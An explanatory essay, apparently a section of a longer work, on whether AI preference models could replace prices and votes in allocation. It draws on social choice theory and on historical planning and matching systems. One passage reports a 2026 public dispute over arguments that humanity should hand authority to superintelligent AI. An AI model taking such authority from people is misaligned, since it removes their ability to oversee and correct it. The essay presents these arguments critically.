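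Perfectly loyal AI agents can also leave both sides worse off than they could have been. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, imagine two companies choosing AI agents to negotiate a contract. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second company can also add a tool that looks up market prices and strengthens its bargaining position. Each company does best with a cheap model whatever the other chooses, and the second also adds the tool. Each ends up with a payoff of 3.90, when they would have had 3.91 and 4.23 with expensive models and no tool.

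Banning the tool would raise their combined payoff from 7.80 to 8.47, although the second company would get slightly less. Madmon and Tennenholtz conclude that platforms should influence which agents people use, for example through bans or payments. But clients would then also have to trust a platform with that power to be loyal to them.

### Good results that raise the next target

Planners also need honest information from producers. Like the kiln operator, Soviet managers often hid spare capacity because planners based a factory's next target on its latest output. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*.

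Suppose the manager of a tile factory gets a bonus of 10 for meeting a target of 100 tiles, and 1 more for every 10 extra tiles. She can make 120 in a good year. If she does, she earns 12, but her target for the next year rises to 120, which she will meet only if nothing breaks down. If the chance of a breakdown is one in two, she can expect 12 + 5 = 17 over the two years. If she instead makes exactly 100 tiles each year, she earns 20.

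Sensors would make it harder for a kiln operator to hide an idle kiln, but she could still run it slowly or not disclose a better way to load it. An AI planner that revised its estimates every night could make the problem worse, because a good day would raise the next day's target. The planner could commit to leaving targets unchanged for five years, but then it would have to ignore evidence that its plan was out of date.

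Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, describe how China preserved incentives by letting firms sell whatever they produced beyond the state's goals on a free market. A manager then gains by producing more, as long as the state doesn't raise its goals in response. But this solution brings back markets for part of what firms make.

A simulation in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) appears to show that a planner can get honest reports. Participants who exaggerated did worse than those who told the truth. But the test relied on penalties chosen for a particular kind of exaggeration, and Fernández Salguero acknowledges that it did not use a true Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule. In a separate test, the planner had an average loss of 0.10, compared with 0.27 for the better of two simulated markets (lower is better).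 That comparison favoured the planner, which knew the inputs each industry needed, while about 41% of industries in a typical simulated market had no firm.

### Wants that are dangerous to reveal

People also hide what they want when they fear the consequences of revealing it. The economist Timur Kuran calls this *preference falsification* and used it to explain why the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe surprised almost everybody.

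Suppose ten people all dislike their government. One will protest alone. The second and third will each join if at least two others are protesting, the fourth needs three others, the fifth needs four, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. At first, only one person protests. Then the second person becomes slightly angrier and needs only one other. She joins the first, which is enough for the third to join, then the fourth, and so on until all ten are protesting. A preference model trained on their public behaviour up to the day before would have classified nine of them as content.

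A model that could read citizens' private messages might have inferred their preferences better, but only until they found out and became careful there too, since a government that could detect dissent could also punish it. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule makes honesty the best strategy in the decision at hand, but it can't stop officials from using people's answers against them later.

A secret ballot lets frightened people vote honestly, because officials can count the votes without knowing who cast them. But a preference model has to link a person to her wants to choose a heater for her or vote on her behalf. The models could perhaps run on people's own phones and send the government only anonymous totals, but people who feared the government would still have to trust that it received nothing else.

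## How many preferences become one binding decision

Even if a council knew exactly what every resident wanted, and nobody had any reason to fear or mislead the government, the council would still need a rule for choosing between conflicting preferences and a reason for the losers to accept that rule.

### A park or a car park

Three residents live beside a vacant plot. One is rich and would pay 100 for a car park there. Her two neighbours want a park instead, and would pay 20 and 30 for it. The council could count these preferences in at least three ways:

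| Rule | Car park | Park | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up what people would pay | 100 | 50 | Car park |
| Count one vote each | 1 | 2 | Park |
| Count the rich resident's money at one fifth | 20 | 50 | Park |

All three rules use the same facts, so a more accurate preference model wouldn't settle the matter.

The last rule needs a justification for the fraction. Suppose the rich resident has five times the income of either neighbour, and the benefit of an extra unit of money is inversely proportional to a person's income. Her 100 then represents as much benefit as a neighbour's 20. Economists often assume this inverse relationship, and it is plausible on average, but the three figures provide no evidence for it. The council doesn't need the exact fraction, because any fraction below a half leads to the park.

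The residents might also strike a bargain of the kind Krier describes. The rich resident could pay her neighbours 25 and 35 to accept the car park and still be 40 better off, so all three would prefer this to the park. But she has no reason to pay unless they have some right to stop her. If the council builds whatever has the highest total, she gets her car park without paying. Payments are also unlikely to settle a dispute about abortion.

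### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that some reasonable-sounding demands on a decision rule can't all hold together. He considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a single ranking for the group, and asked for five things:

- The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- The group's ranking is consistent, so if it puts A above B and B above C, it puts A above C.
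- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order for any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

*Arrow's theorem* shows that no rule can satisfy all five. Majority voting fails on consistency, which becomes visible if the council adds a library to the options:

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
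|---|---|---|---|
| Rich resident | Car park | Library | Park |
| First neighbour | Library | Park | Car park |
| Second neighbour | Park | Car park | Library |

Two of the three prefer the car park to the library, two prefer the library to the park, and two prefer the park to the car park. Whichever option the council picks, a majority would rather have one of the others.

A points system avoids the circle but breaks the fourth condition. With two points for a first choice and one for a second, all three options score 3. If the rich resident then decides she likes the library least, the park scores 4 and the car park still scores 3. The park is now ahead of the car park, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

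The theorem assumes everyone's rankings are honest and complete, so it would apply even to a perfect preference model, whereas the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is about people's reasons to lie. It doesn't show that groups can't make sensible decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* reports that some critics think it unreasonable to require all the conditions at once. A council could give up the fourth condition and use points, but it would have to watch who writes the list of options, since adding a library to the list can change whether the park or the car park wins. AI systems that can draft hundreds of options would make it easier to influence the result this way.

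### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Arrow allowed rules to use only rankings. He held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that excluding such comparisons is largely responsible for Arrow's impossibility result. Suppose the council knew how much each option would add to each person's welfare, on a scale that meant the same for everyone. It could then choose the option with the largest total. Ranking options by total welfare never produces a cycle, respects unanimity and lets no one person dictate the result, and the comparison between the park and the car park doesn't depend on the library. The council could also use the same information to choose whatever is best for the worst-off resident.

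A preference model estimates how strongly each person wants things, which is information Arrow excluded. But Sen proved that Arrow's theorem still applies if the strength of preferences is only measured separately for each person.

Suppose the model infers that the first neighbour is indifferent between getting a park for certain and tossing a coin for either a library or nothing. The park is therefore worth half as much to her as the library. The model can record these values as 4 and 8, or as 8 and 16, and both pairs predict the same choices. Suppose it also records the rich resident's gain from the car park as 10 and the second neighbour's gain from the park as 5. Adding up the gains then favours the car park by 10 to 9 with the first pair, but the park by 13 to 10 with the second.

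Watching the first neighbour for another ten years wouldn't show which pair to use, because all her choices are between things that happen to her. If she gives up a day to help Cleo, that shows how much she cares about Cleo, but not whose welfare changed more.

People compare welfare all the time, often with confidence. Most would agree that a heater does more good in Cleo's cold flat than in Ada's garage, and they would cite Cleo's health and the temperature of her bedroom as evidence. Sen wanted public decisions to use evidence of this kind, including information about what people are able to do and be. AI could help collect it, but somebody has to make the value judgements about which facts count as welfare and how much weight each one gets. A paper published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking describes Arrow's framework as a refusal to make such judgements explicitly. A planner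 that relied on behaviour alone would still make them, but nobody could see them. It might also give Cleo too little, because someone who has been cold for years may have stopped asking for much.

Even if every preference is known, someone must decide which ones should count. In an example of Sen's, two people have one copy of a racy novel. The prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let his friend read it. The friend would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each may decide only about his own reading, the friend reads it and the prude doesn't. Yet both would prefer the prude to read it. A system that counted every preference it detected would give the book to the prude, even though he would choose not to read it if the decision were his. People seldom vote on how their neighbours should live, but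 a model trained on their conversations would detect many of their preferences about it.

### Adding up welfare

Altman's idea is for an AI to talk to everyone and then work out what would be best overall. To do that, it would need a way to combine people's answers. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known arguments for adding them up, as utilitarians do.

Harsanyi argued that a rational person with an equal chance of turning out to be any of the residents would choose whatever gives the residents the highest average welfare.

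The other argument is a theorem. It assumes that the council and every resident treat risk in the standard way, valuing a coin toss between two outcomes at the midpoint of the outcomes' values, and that the council is indifferent between two options whenever every resident is. The council's valuation can then depend only on the residents' valuations, and if every resident values an option halfway between two others, the council must too. The only formula that meets these conditions is a weighted sum of the residents' valuations, apart from a constant. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so the council would still have to justify counting the rich resident's 100 at one fifth.

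The main objection to adding up preferences is that the total doesn't depend on who gains and who loses. Suppose the waterworks would benefit each of 1,000 households by 0.02, through lower bills, and harm the guesthouse owner by 10. The total is 20 − 10 = 10, so under this rule the council should build it. A person with an equal chance of being any of the 1,001 would accept that gamble. But the guesthouse owner took no such gamble, and she may not see why a thousand tiny savings should outweigh her livelihood. The philosopher John Rawls made this objection central to his case against utilitarianism, which he accused of ignoring the distinction between persons.

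Harsanyi could answer that the figure of 10 already includes all her misery, and that refusing to build also has victims, who are harder to see. That is a good answer when the small benefits are things like fewer illnesses. Samothrakis's village plan goes to the other extreme. It rates each option only by the result for whoever that option serves worst, so it could sacrifice large benefits to everyone else for a trivial gain to one group. A computer can maximise either quantity, but the data don't determine which one it should maximise.

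### What a vote does besides report a preference

If Erika would gladly sell her piano for 45, a buyer who predicts this correctly still needs her to agree to the sale. Similarly, voters give permission as well as information. A model might predict perfectly that most residents would approve the waterworks, but the residents would not have authorised anyone to build it.

In *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) assess proposals to let language models summarise opinions, combine them or predict people's votes. They judge the proposals against six democratic values, including equality and authorisation. They conclude that the models should not be used in formal decisions, but could help people find information and argue with one another beforehand.

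One objection is that the guesthouse owner never authorised the waterworks either, since she voted against it. Lazar and Manuali answer that she can see that the count treated her like everybody else, and so can accept a result she dislikes. An opaque verdict from an AI system gives her no such assurance, even if the result is the same. Germany's constitutional court applied a similar standard in 2009, when it ruled against the voting computers used in a federal election because citizens without technical expertise couldn't check the essential steps. Checking a preference model would be harder still, and would require access to the private data of everyone it covered.

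Elections also remove officials. Suppose the mayor's office runs the preference models, and they show that 55% of residents want the mayor to stay. Her opponents have no independent count to compare this with, and the mayor controls the evidence that decides whether she keeps her job. An outside company could run the models instead, but residents would then need some way to dismiss the company.

Before a vote, people can change their minds in front of one another. A resident who supported the waterworks because of lead in the old pipes may tell a meeting that the test found none and that she has changed her mind. An up-to-date model would record her new opinion, but her neighbours would not hear her reason for it.

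"One person, one vote" also requires more than giving each vote equal weight. Models predict some groups' opinions better than others', so people can have unequal influence even when their predicted votes count equally. And even if the predictions were equally accurate for everyone, people would have contributed data to the decision without taking part in it. How much that matters is debatable. It hardly matters when someone is choosing a brand of soap, but laws can imprison people, and many philosophers think those who live under laws should have an equal part in making them.

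### Voters who already delegate

Supporters of AI representation can reply that few real elections match this description. Gudiño-Rosero points out that modern democracies depend on parties, elected representatives and other intermediaries to collect and interpret what people want. Lazar and Manuali concede that politicians often represent voters badly. Many people never vote, and even more never attend a public meeting. Some binding decisions, such as where to set interest rates, never go to voters. If the guesthouse owner is too ill to campaign, a model that presented her case accurately could serve her better than a councillor who has never heard of her.

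This reply refutes the view that a decision has authority only if everyone takes part personally, but it is a weaker defence of inferred votes. A central bank sets interest rates because a legislature gave it that power and can take it back. A citizen makes a comparable arrangement when she appoints an AI delegate, checks its work and can dismiss it, but not when a ministry predicts her vote from her shopping.

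A council could publish the models' estimates of the views of people who currently go unheard, and require councillors to respond. This would improve on public meetings dominated by older homeowners without adding votes that nobody had cast. Some people abstain on purpose, and counting a predicted vote for them would override that choice.

### Whether losers accept the result

Political scientists use the term *losers' consent* for the losing side's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether AI could increase it. In their study, 181 American online workers voted on three proposals about work, such as raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour. An AI had earlier interviewed about half of them for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half explored a display that arranged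 other participants by how strongly a language model predicted they would support each proposal, with recordings about the experiences behind their views. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them, an outcome the researchers had arranged.

The display increased trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. It also made people somewhat more willing to comply, by 0.34, though that estimate is less certain. It did not noticeably change support for the policies, so people seem to have accepted losing without coming to agree with the decision.

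The interview alone made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but didn't significantly increase their trust. It also weakened the effect of the display, which increased trust by only about 0.18 among people who had been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants had become more invested and so were more resentful when they lost. One of these participants said that if a proposal failed, "I wouldn't feel that I was heard". These results cast doubt on the idea that people will accept an AI system's decisions because it has listened to them at length.

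Participants also trusted the display more than they should have. The researchers had chosen which profiles to show so that the predicted support matched the result they were about to announce. Supporters and opponents of the higher minimum wage each saw a crowd that leaned against their own view. An official could use the same technique to win acceptance for a decision that most people opposed. So people's acceptance of a decision doesn't by itself show that it was legitimate.

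Participants in that study believed that people had voted. The results are worse when AI makes the decision itself. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2020 German experiment by Starke and Lünich, in which people regarded AI as more legitimate when it supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them, and consistently saw fully autonomous decisions as illegitimate. In a survey experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), even useful applications in routine tasks reduced people's sense of control, although they increased trust in the government. After the researchers pointed out the risks of delegating to AI, 65.6% to 70.5% of respondents wanted less of it.

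American polls mostly show doubts about letting AI make important decisions. YouGov (2026) found that 23% of US adult citizens trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64% trusted it not much or not at all. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72% of US adults have used a major AI tool, but US adults still prefer people to make consequential decisions.

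The Heartland Institute (2025), an advocacy group, reported an exception to public resistance. In its poll of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39, 41% supported a theoretical proposal to let advanced AI control most public policy decisions, as did 55% of those who called themselves conservatives. The institute presented the result as shocking, and people may answer a theoretical question more freely than they would vote in a referendum. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that public resistance is permanent.

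### The dispute of November 2026

In autumn 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about how much authority people should hand to machines. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, criticised what he saw as a widespread assumption in the industry that AI will increasingly control governments and companies. He made this criticism in an October lecture at Harvard, which he adapted in November as *The Silent Consensus*. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his view that insiders assume this because they think it is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good.

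The argument became a dispute about Anthropic on November 25. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some of the company's employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. By Mills's account, they reason that if AI has proved better than people at curing diseases and preventing disasters, people would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, to insist on staying in control. They compare insisting on control to continuing to drive when self-driving cars are safer.

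Mills also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had told an interviewer that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps based on human values. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often advocated human control, and that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

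Rival executives took the other side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Two weeks earlier, the writer Ruxandra Teslo had set out the principle behind this position in *Handing over humanity* (2026), arguing that even a benevolent AI ruler would leave people little room to determine their own future.

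Amodei answered the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination. He accused Axios of confusing letting AI govern society, which he opposes, with letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which can save lives. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with that criticism.

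Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) observed that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks, and Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from his writing. Everyone involved had commercial interests at stake. Anthropic had become a public company the week before, its rivals sell competing products, and the public strongly dislikes the idea of a handover. In a November poll by Blue Rose Research, 68% of about 2,000 American adults wanted humans to make all major decisions, as Teslo (2026) reports in *Building an unpopular world*. (ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, dismissed an earlier AI survey by the same firm as Democratic Party messaging.)

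Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is sensible, and his critics' public statements are compatible with it. The comparison with self-driving cars works because the passenger has chosen the destination, so everyone can agree on what counts as driving well. The three residents beside the vacant plot haven't agreed on what they want built there. AI could design an excellent park or car park, but no safety record would show which to build.

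The distinction is harder to apply when a task includes a choice between people. Dividing an economy's output would involve both an enormous calculation and a decision about whether to count the rich resident's money in full or at one fifth. The economy in Amodei's 2024 essay would therefore count as government by AI, unless people chose the values the AI used and could change them later.

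## What allocation systems without ordinary market prices have shown

Several organisations allocate goods without ordinary market prices. In most, people choose the goals, and an office or a computer works out who gets what. None has relied on detailed models of each person's wants, but their records show which facts the people in charge lacked and whether a preference model could have supplied them.

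### Soviet planning by material balances

Soviet households bought goods at prices the state set, while factories received most of their steel and coal by administrative order. To decide these orders, planners drew up a *material balance* for each important good, a table with its sources on one side and its uses on the other. Suppose factories and railways need 110 tonnes of steel, and the mills expect to make 100. The planners can raise the mills' target by 10 tonnes, but the mills then need more inputs. Cockshott and Cottrell's program would trace all these extra needs. Planners working by hand could trace only a few, so they often cut somebody's allocation instead.

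*Material Balances*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that when a good ran short, planners allocated it by a list of priorities instead of raising its price. The sectors closest to making consumer goods were typically at the bottom. A perfect preference model would have done little for a family waiting for a heater, because the planners had already decided that other uses of steel came first. Managers who expected high targets also ordered more inputs than they needed and hid capacity, which the ratchet effect encouraged.

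The plans were also late. *Soviet Planning Archives* (Markevich and Gregory, 2003) uses government and ministry files from the 1930s. Most metal enterprises got final approval for their 1937 plans in August or September of that year. Until then they worked from drafts, which almost any superior could change. In early 1933, the Politburo tripled Kazakhstan's allocation of vehicles after the government had approved their distribution plan. The aviation industry minister complained in 1946 that it would be better to have one plan than to change it twenty times.

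Markevich and Gregory point out that late approval of plans doesn't prove an economy is unplanned, since governments and universities also start fiscal years without approved budgets. Computers could have removed much of the delay, but they wouldn't have stopped the Politburo from intervening or made ministries more open with Gosplan, the state planning commission. Ministries tried to withhold individual enterprises' plans from Gosplan, and even argued that sharing basic information would endanger national security.

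### Computer networks in the Soviet Union and Chile

The Soviet computer scientist Viktor Glushkov wanted to manage the economy through a national computer network called OGAS, the All-State Automated System of Management. The state never built it, so it provides no evidence of how well such a network would have planned. *InterNyet* (Gerovitch, 2008) traces how Party and government agencies debated and revised such proposals in the 1960s and 1970s. The historian Benjamin Peters attributes the failure to build OGAS to unregulated competition among self-interested institutions. That is plausible, because a ministry that hid its figures from Gosplan had little reason to welcome a network that would report them automatically.

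Chile built more of its system, with a single mainframe computer. In 1971, Salvador Allende's socialist government was rapidly nationalising industry, and it brought in the British management theorist Stafford Beer to help manage the new state firms. The result was Cybersyn, which the historian Eden Medina describes in *Project Cybersyn*. By the time of the military coup in September 1973, its four parts had reached very different stages:

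| Part | Purpose | State by September 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Telex network | Send factories' figures to the capital each day | In regular use |
| Statistical software | Warn of unusual changes in those figures | Running, but too slow to give early warning |
| Economic simulator | Try out policies in advance | Experimental |
| Operations room | Display information to decision-makers | A prototype that showed hand-drawn slides |

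The telex network was most useful in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike. Officials exchanged about 2,000 messages a day to learn which roads were open and to direct fuel and materials to where people needed them most. This helped the government survive until Allende reached a political compromise. Afterwards, officials could compile daily production reports from figures a few days old, whereas earlier statistics had taken six months.

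The statistician Cosma Shalizi concludes in *Project Cybersyn* (2022), his notes on Medina's book, that Cybersyn was "in no sense a planning system". The finished version would have been what managers now call a dashboard. It could have shown that a mill's output had fallen, but not whether the remaining steel should go into rails or ploughs. The closest Beer came to measuring what people wanted was a dial on which citizens could show how satisfied they were. His team built a handful of prototypes. Even a working dial would have shown only that people were unhappy, not what they wanted instead.

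### Planning inside Walmart and Amazon

In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argue that large companies already plan on the scale of a national economy. Walmart sells more than $600 billion of goods a year. Software forecasts sales and helps managers decide what to send to each shop, and the shops don't bid against one another for goods. Amazon also predicts what customers in each region will buy, and moves stock to nearby warehouses before they order it. In 2013, it obtained a patent on sending parcels towards an area before anyone there had bought the contents.

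The usual reply is that these firms buy, sell and borrow at outside prices. A Walmart manager choosing between road and rail can look up the price of diesel without working out what that diesel is worth to a fishing fleet. Customers also test the firms' forecasts. If Amazon sends 500 heaters to a city where people don't want them, they sit in a warehouse and the company loses money. Amazon also isn't entirely planned, since independent sellers set their own prices and account for about 60% of the items sold in its store.

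Phillips and Rozworski answer with the case of Sears, an American retailer whose chairman made its divisions compete with one another from 2008. The divisions fought over resources, and Sears filed for bankruptcy in 2018. It had been losing customers to rivals for years, so the internal market was probably not the only cause, but the case suggests that adding markets inside a firm can make coordination worse. Walmart and Amazon are good evidence that central software can forecast demand and move goods on an enormous scale when prices are available, but not that it could do so without them.

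### Food banks that bid with their own currency

Feeding America, a US non-profit, distributes donated food to about 200 regional food banks. It is the most informative case because it has used both a planner and a market, at different times. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes the change, which Prendergast helped design.

Until 2005, headquarters kept the food banks in a queue. A food bank's place depended on how much food it had received compared with the need in its area, estimated mainly from the number of poor people there. The food bank at the front had four to six hours to accept a truckload. If it refused, headquarters still counted the food as received and offered the load to the next food bank.

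The system met its own target almost perfectly, giving a food bank with 1% more need 1.01% more food. But the target treated a pound of potatoes as equal to a pound of cereal. Only about a quarter of the food banks' supplies came through Feeding America, and headquarters knew little about the rest. As a result, headquarters offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. Other food banks got milk or eggs when their fridges were nearly full.

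The replacement is an auction that runs twice each working day:

1. Each food bank starts with a budget of *shares*, a currency that is good only for these auctions. The budget is proportional to need.
2. Headquarters lists the available truckloads, about 50 a day, and food banks submit sealed bids.
3. The highest bidder gets the load and pays its bid. A bid can be negative, so a food bank can earn up to 2,000 shares for taking a load nobody wants.
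4. At midnight, the shares spent that day go back to all the food banks in proportion to need. If they spent 10,000, a food bank with 2% of the total need gets 200.

Many food bank directors distrusted markets. John Arnold, a member of the design group, told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." The group therefore let small food banks borrow shares and bid jointly with others. Arnold became one of the system's keenest users. The system was still running in November 2025, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025).

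The bids revealed differences that headquarters had not suspected. Between 2005 and 2011, food banks bid as many shares for a pound of cereal as for 49 pounds of fresh produce. Food banks with good local supplies typically gave up a lot of low-priced food to get a little more high-priced food, and those with poor supplies did the reverse. Well-supplied food banks also left more of their shares unspent, which lowered prices for the others.

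Prendergast (2022), in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, estimates that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. Collecting food from closer donors saved another $16 million a year. Donations rose by over 100 million pounds, though some of that increase might have happened anyway. What food banks took changed greatly once they could choose, which is strong evidence that headquarters had misjudged their needs.

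A preference model with access to every warehouse's records would have had the data on Idaho's potatoes, but needs that changed quickly would have been harder to track. When Prendergast compared food banks using five-year averages, poorly supplied ones took 20% more cheap food than the queue would have given them. The figure was 94% when he compared them over two-month periods, because many shortages were temporary. A model would need daily information about stocks, fridge space and available lorries to follow such changes.

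Feeding America offered food banks a delegate, an employee who would bid for them based on their description of what they needed. In the period Prendergast studied, food banks used this option only briefly, when a director was on holiday. Directors evidently didn't find bidding too much trouble, though a good AI delegate might be more attractive.

The auction also avoids one of the main objections to prices, that they favour the rich. If shops took only shares, and Cleo received more than Ada because Cleo's flat was cold, Cleo could outbid Ada for a heater. Somebody would still have to decide how to measure need, as Feeding America did before the bidding started. Shares suit food banks unusually well because food banks return to the auction every day and can buy tomorrow what they missed today, whereas Cleo may need only one heater in ten years. The food is also donated, so nobody has to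 use the auction to decide whether a factory should make more cereal.

Participants in the auction can gain by bidding less than an item is worth to them, because winners pay their own bids. Prendergast had argued for charging the winner only the second-highest bid, but the participants preferred a rule that was easy to understand. The auction's success suggests that an allocation system can do a great deal of good even if people sometimes benefit from misstating what they want.

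### A computer that sets electricity prices

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, which leaves no time for buyers and sellers to haggle. In much of the United States, and in a few other countries such as New Zealand, a *system operator* collects bids and uses a computer to coordinate the power stations:

1. Power station owners submit offers stating how much they could produce and at what price.
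2. The operator forecasts how much electricity people will use in each place. Stations that take hours to start get their instructions in advance, often the day before.
3. About every five minutes, the computer finds the cheapest combination of offers that meets demand without overloading any power line, usually by linear programming.
4. Each station receives an output target, and the operator calculates a price for each location, equal to the cost of supplying one more unit there.

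Suppose a western town uses 50 units and an eastern town uses 100. A western station offers up to 200 units at 20 each, and an eastern one offers up to 200 at 50. The line between the towns can carry only 60 units, so the western station produces 110 and the eastern one produces the other 40. Supplying one more unit would cost 20 in the west and 50 in the east, so those are the local prices. If the line could carry 100 units, the western station would supply both towns and the price would be 20 in each. One more unit of capacity on the line would save 30, which can help investors judge whether to build a bigger one.

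These are shadow prices that people pay. The computer does much of what Lange wanted from his planning board, but only for one standard good. Private owners make the offers and buy their gas and equipment at market prices.

The operator does infer demand. Most households never submit a bid, so it predicts their total use from the weather, the time of day and past consumption. This works well because the operator needs only totals for each place, and instruments detect a mistake within seconds. It works much worse in a severe shortage, when somebody has to decide who goes without power. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, the wholesale price reached its limit of $9,000 per megawatt-hour, and millions of homes lost power. Most residents had no way to show which uses of electricity they could give up. Preference models could help, for example by arranging in advance to pause a household's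 car charger but keep its medical equipment running.

Operators don't always trust the bids either. In the example, the full line leaves the east dependent on its own station for the last 40 units, so the owner could offer them at 500 instead of 50 and still sell them. American operators check for this kind of market power and can replace a suspicious offer with an estimate of the station's costs. They infer what a seller would accept, but from measurable things such as fuel use and the market price of gas.

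### Hospital and school places without money

Prendergast describes special currencies and ranked lists as two ways to get people to reveal what they want. Ranked lists determine where most new American doctors train. Applicants rank hospital programmes, the programmes rank applicants, and a computer matches them using a form of deferred acceptance. The system offers more than 40,000 positions each year. Hospitals pay their trainees, but they can't win a particular applicant by raising the salary once the lists are in.

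Many cities assign school places in a similar way, and the details of the rule matter a great deal. Under Boston's old system, each school gave its places first to children who had ranked it first. A family that put a popular school first and missed out could find that its second choice was full. Parents who understood this put a safer school at the top, while others lost places by ranking schools honestly. Boston switched to deferred acceptance in 2005. A child rejected by her first choice now competes for her second as if she had ranked it first, so her family has no reason to disguise its preferences.

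New York City began using deferred acceptance to assign students to high schools in 2003. Before that, about 30,000 students a year ended up at schools they hadn't listed. In the new system's first year, that number fell to about 3,000, according to the economists who helped design it. The city replaced several rounds of letters at the same time, so not all of the improvement came from the matching rule. Still, a central computer produced much better results without prices, because it had better information from families and a better way to use it.

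The lists leave out how strongly people feel. If two children rank the same school first, a lottery may decide between them, even if one would be almost as happy elsewhere. Rankings also do little to correct a shortage. A match between trainees and hospitals is stable if no trainee and hospital would both prefer each other to what they have. The economist Alvin Roth proved that if a hospital can't fill all its positions in one stable match, it gets exactly the same trainees in every other stable match. Choosing a different stable match therefore can't help a rural hospital where nobody wants to work. The hospital may need to pay more, or somebody may need to send doctors there.

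Preference models could help families and doctors write their lists, particularly when there are hundreds of options. Replacing the lists would be harder to justify, because applicants often form their rankings during interviews and visits. A model of what a student wanted in the autumn might be out of date by the time the lists were due.

### A simulated planner that beat a market

The most favourable recent result for planning is from a simulation Fernández Salguero published in June 2026. It compares a central planner with an ordinary market and a market with extra protection against shortages, in invented economies of 150 sectors. It gives each system a loss score based on 11 kinds of failure, including unmet needs, inequality and pollution. In five test economies held out from the main set, the planner's average loss was 0.11 and the ordinary market's was 0.31. The planner also beat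 the market with extra protection, and it won in all 100 further economies.

Fernández Salguero acknowledges that the design favours the planner, the only system that uses the table of inputs each sector needs. The simulated firms don't buy inputs from one another, so their prices can't serve the purpose Mises thought prices had. In a representative economy, about 41% of sectors have no firm, because the program assigns 140 firms at random to the 150 sectors and never lets them move. A real entrepreneur who noticed that nobody was making heaters could start making them, but in the simulation heaters would stay scarce however high their price rose.

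The scoring also favors the planner. It records zero violations of people's rights by the planner, whatever the planner does, and counts everything the planner produces as available to consumers, including steel that other factories would use up. Unlike the markets, the planner also has a rule to protect essential goods. In a simulated fuel crisis, it left about 8% of essential demand unmet, compared with 78% in the ordinary market. That is a good argument for emergency reserves or rationing, which a country with markets can also have.

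Rerunning the same program can't remove these advantages, because every run contains them. Fernández Salguero recommends giving both systems the same production methods and letting firms enter empty sectors. The test would also need simulated people whose wants the planner had to discover. The planner currently receives the true demand for each good with some random error, and its estimates were off by only about 3% on average in the economy where he checked them. A preference model would have to match that accuracy before a planner could use it.
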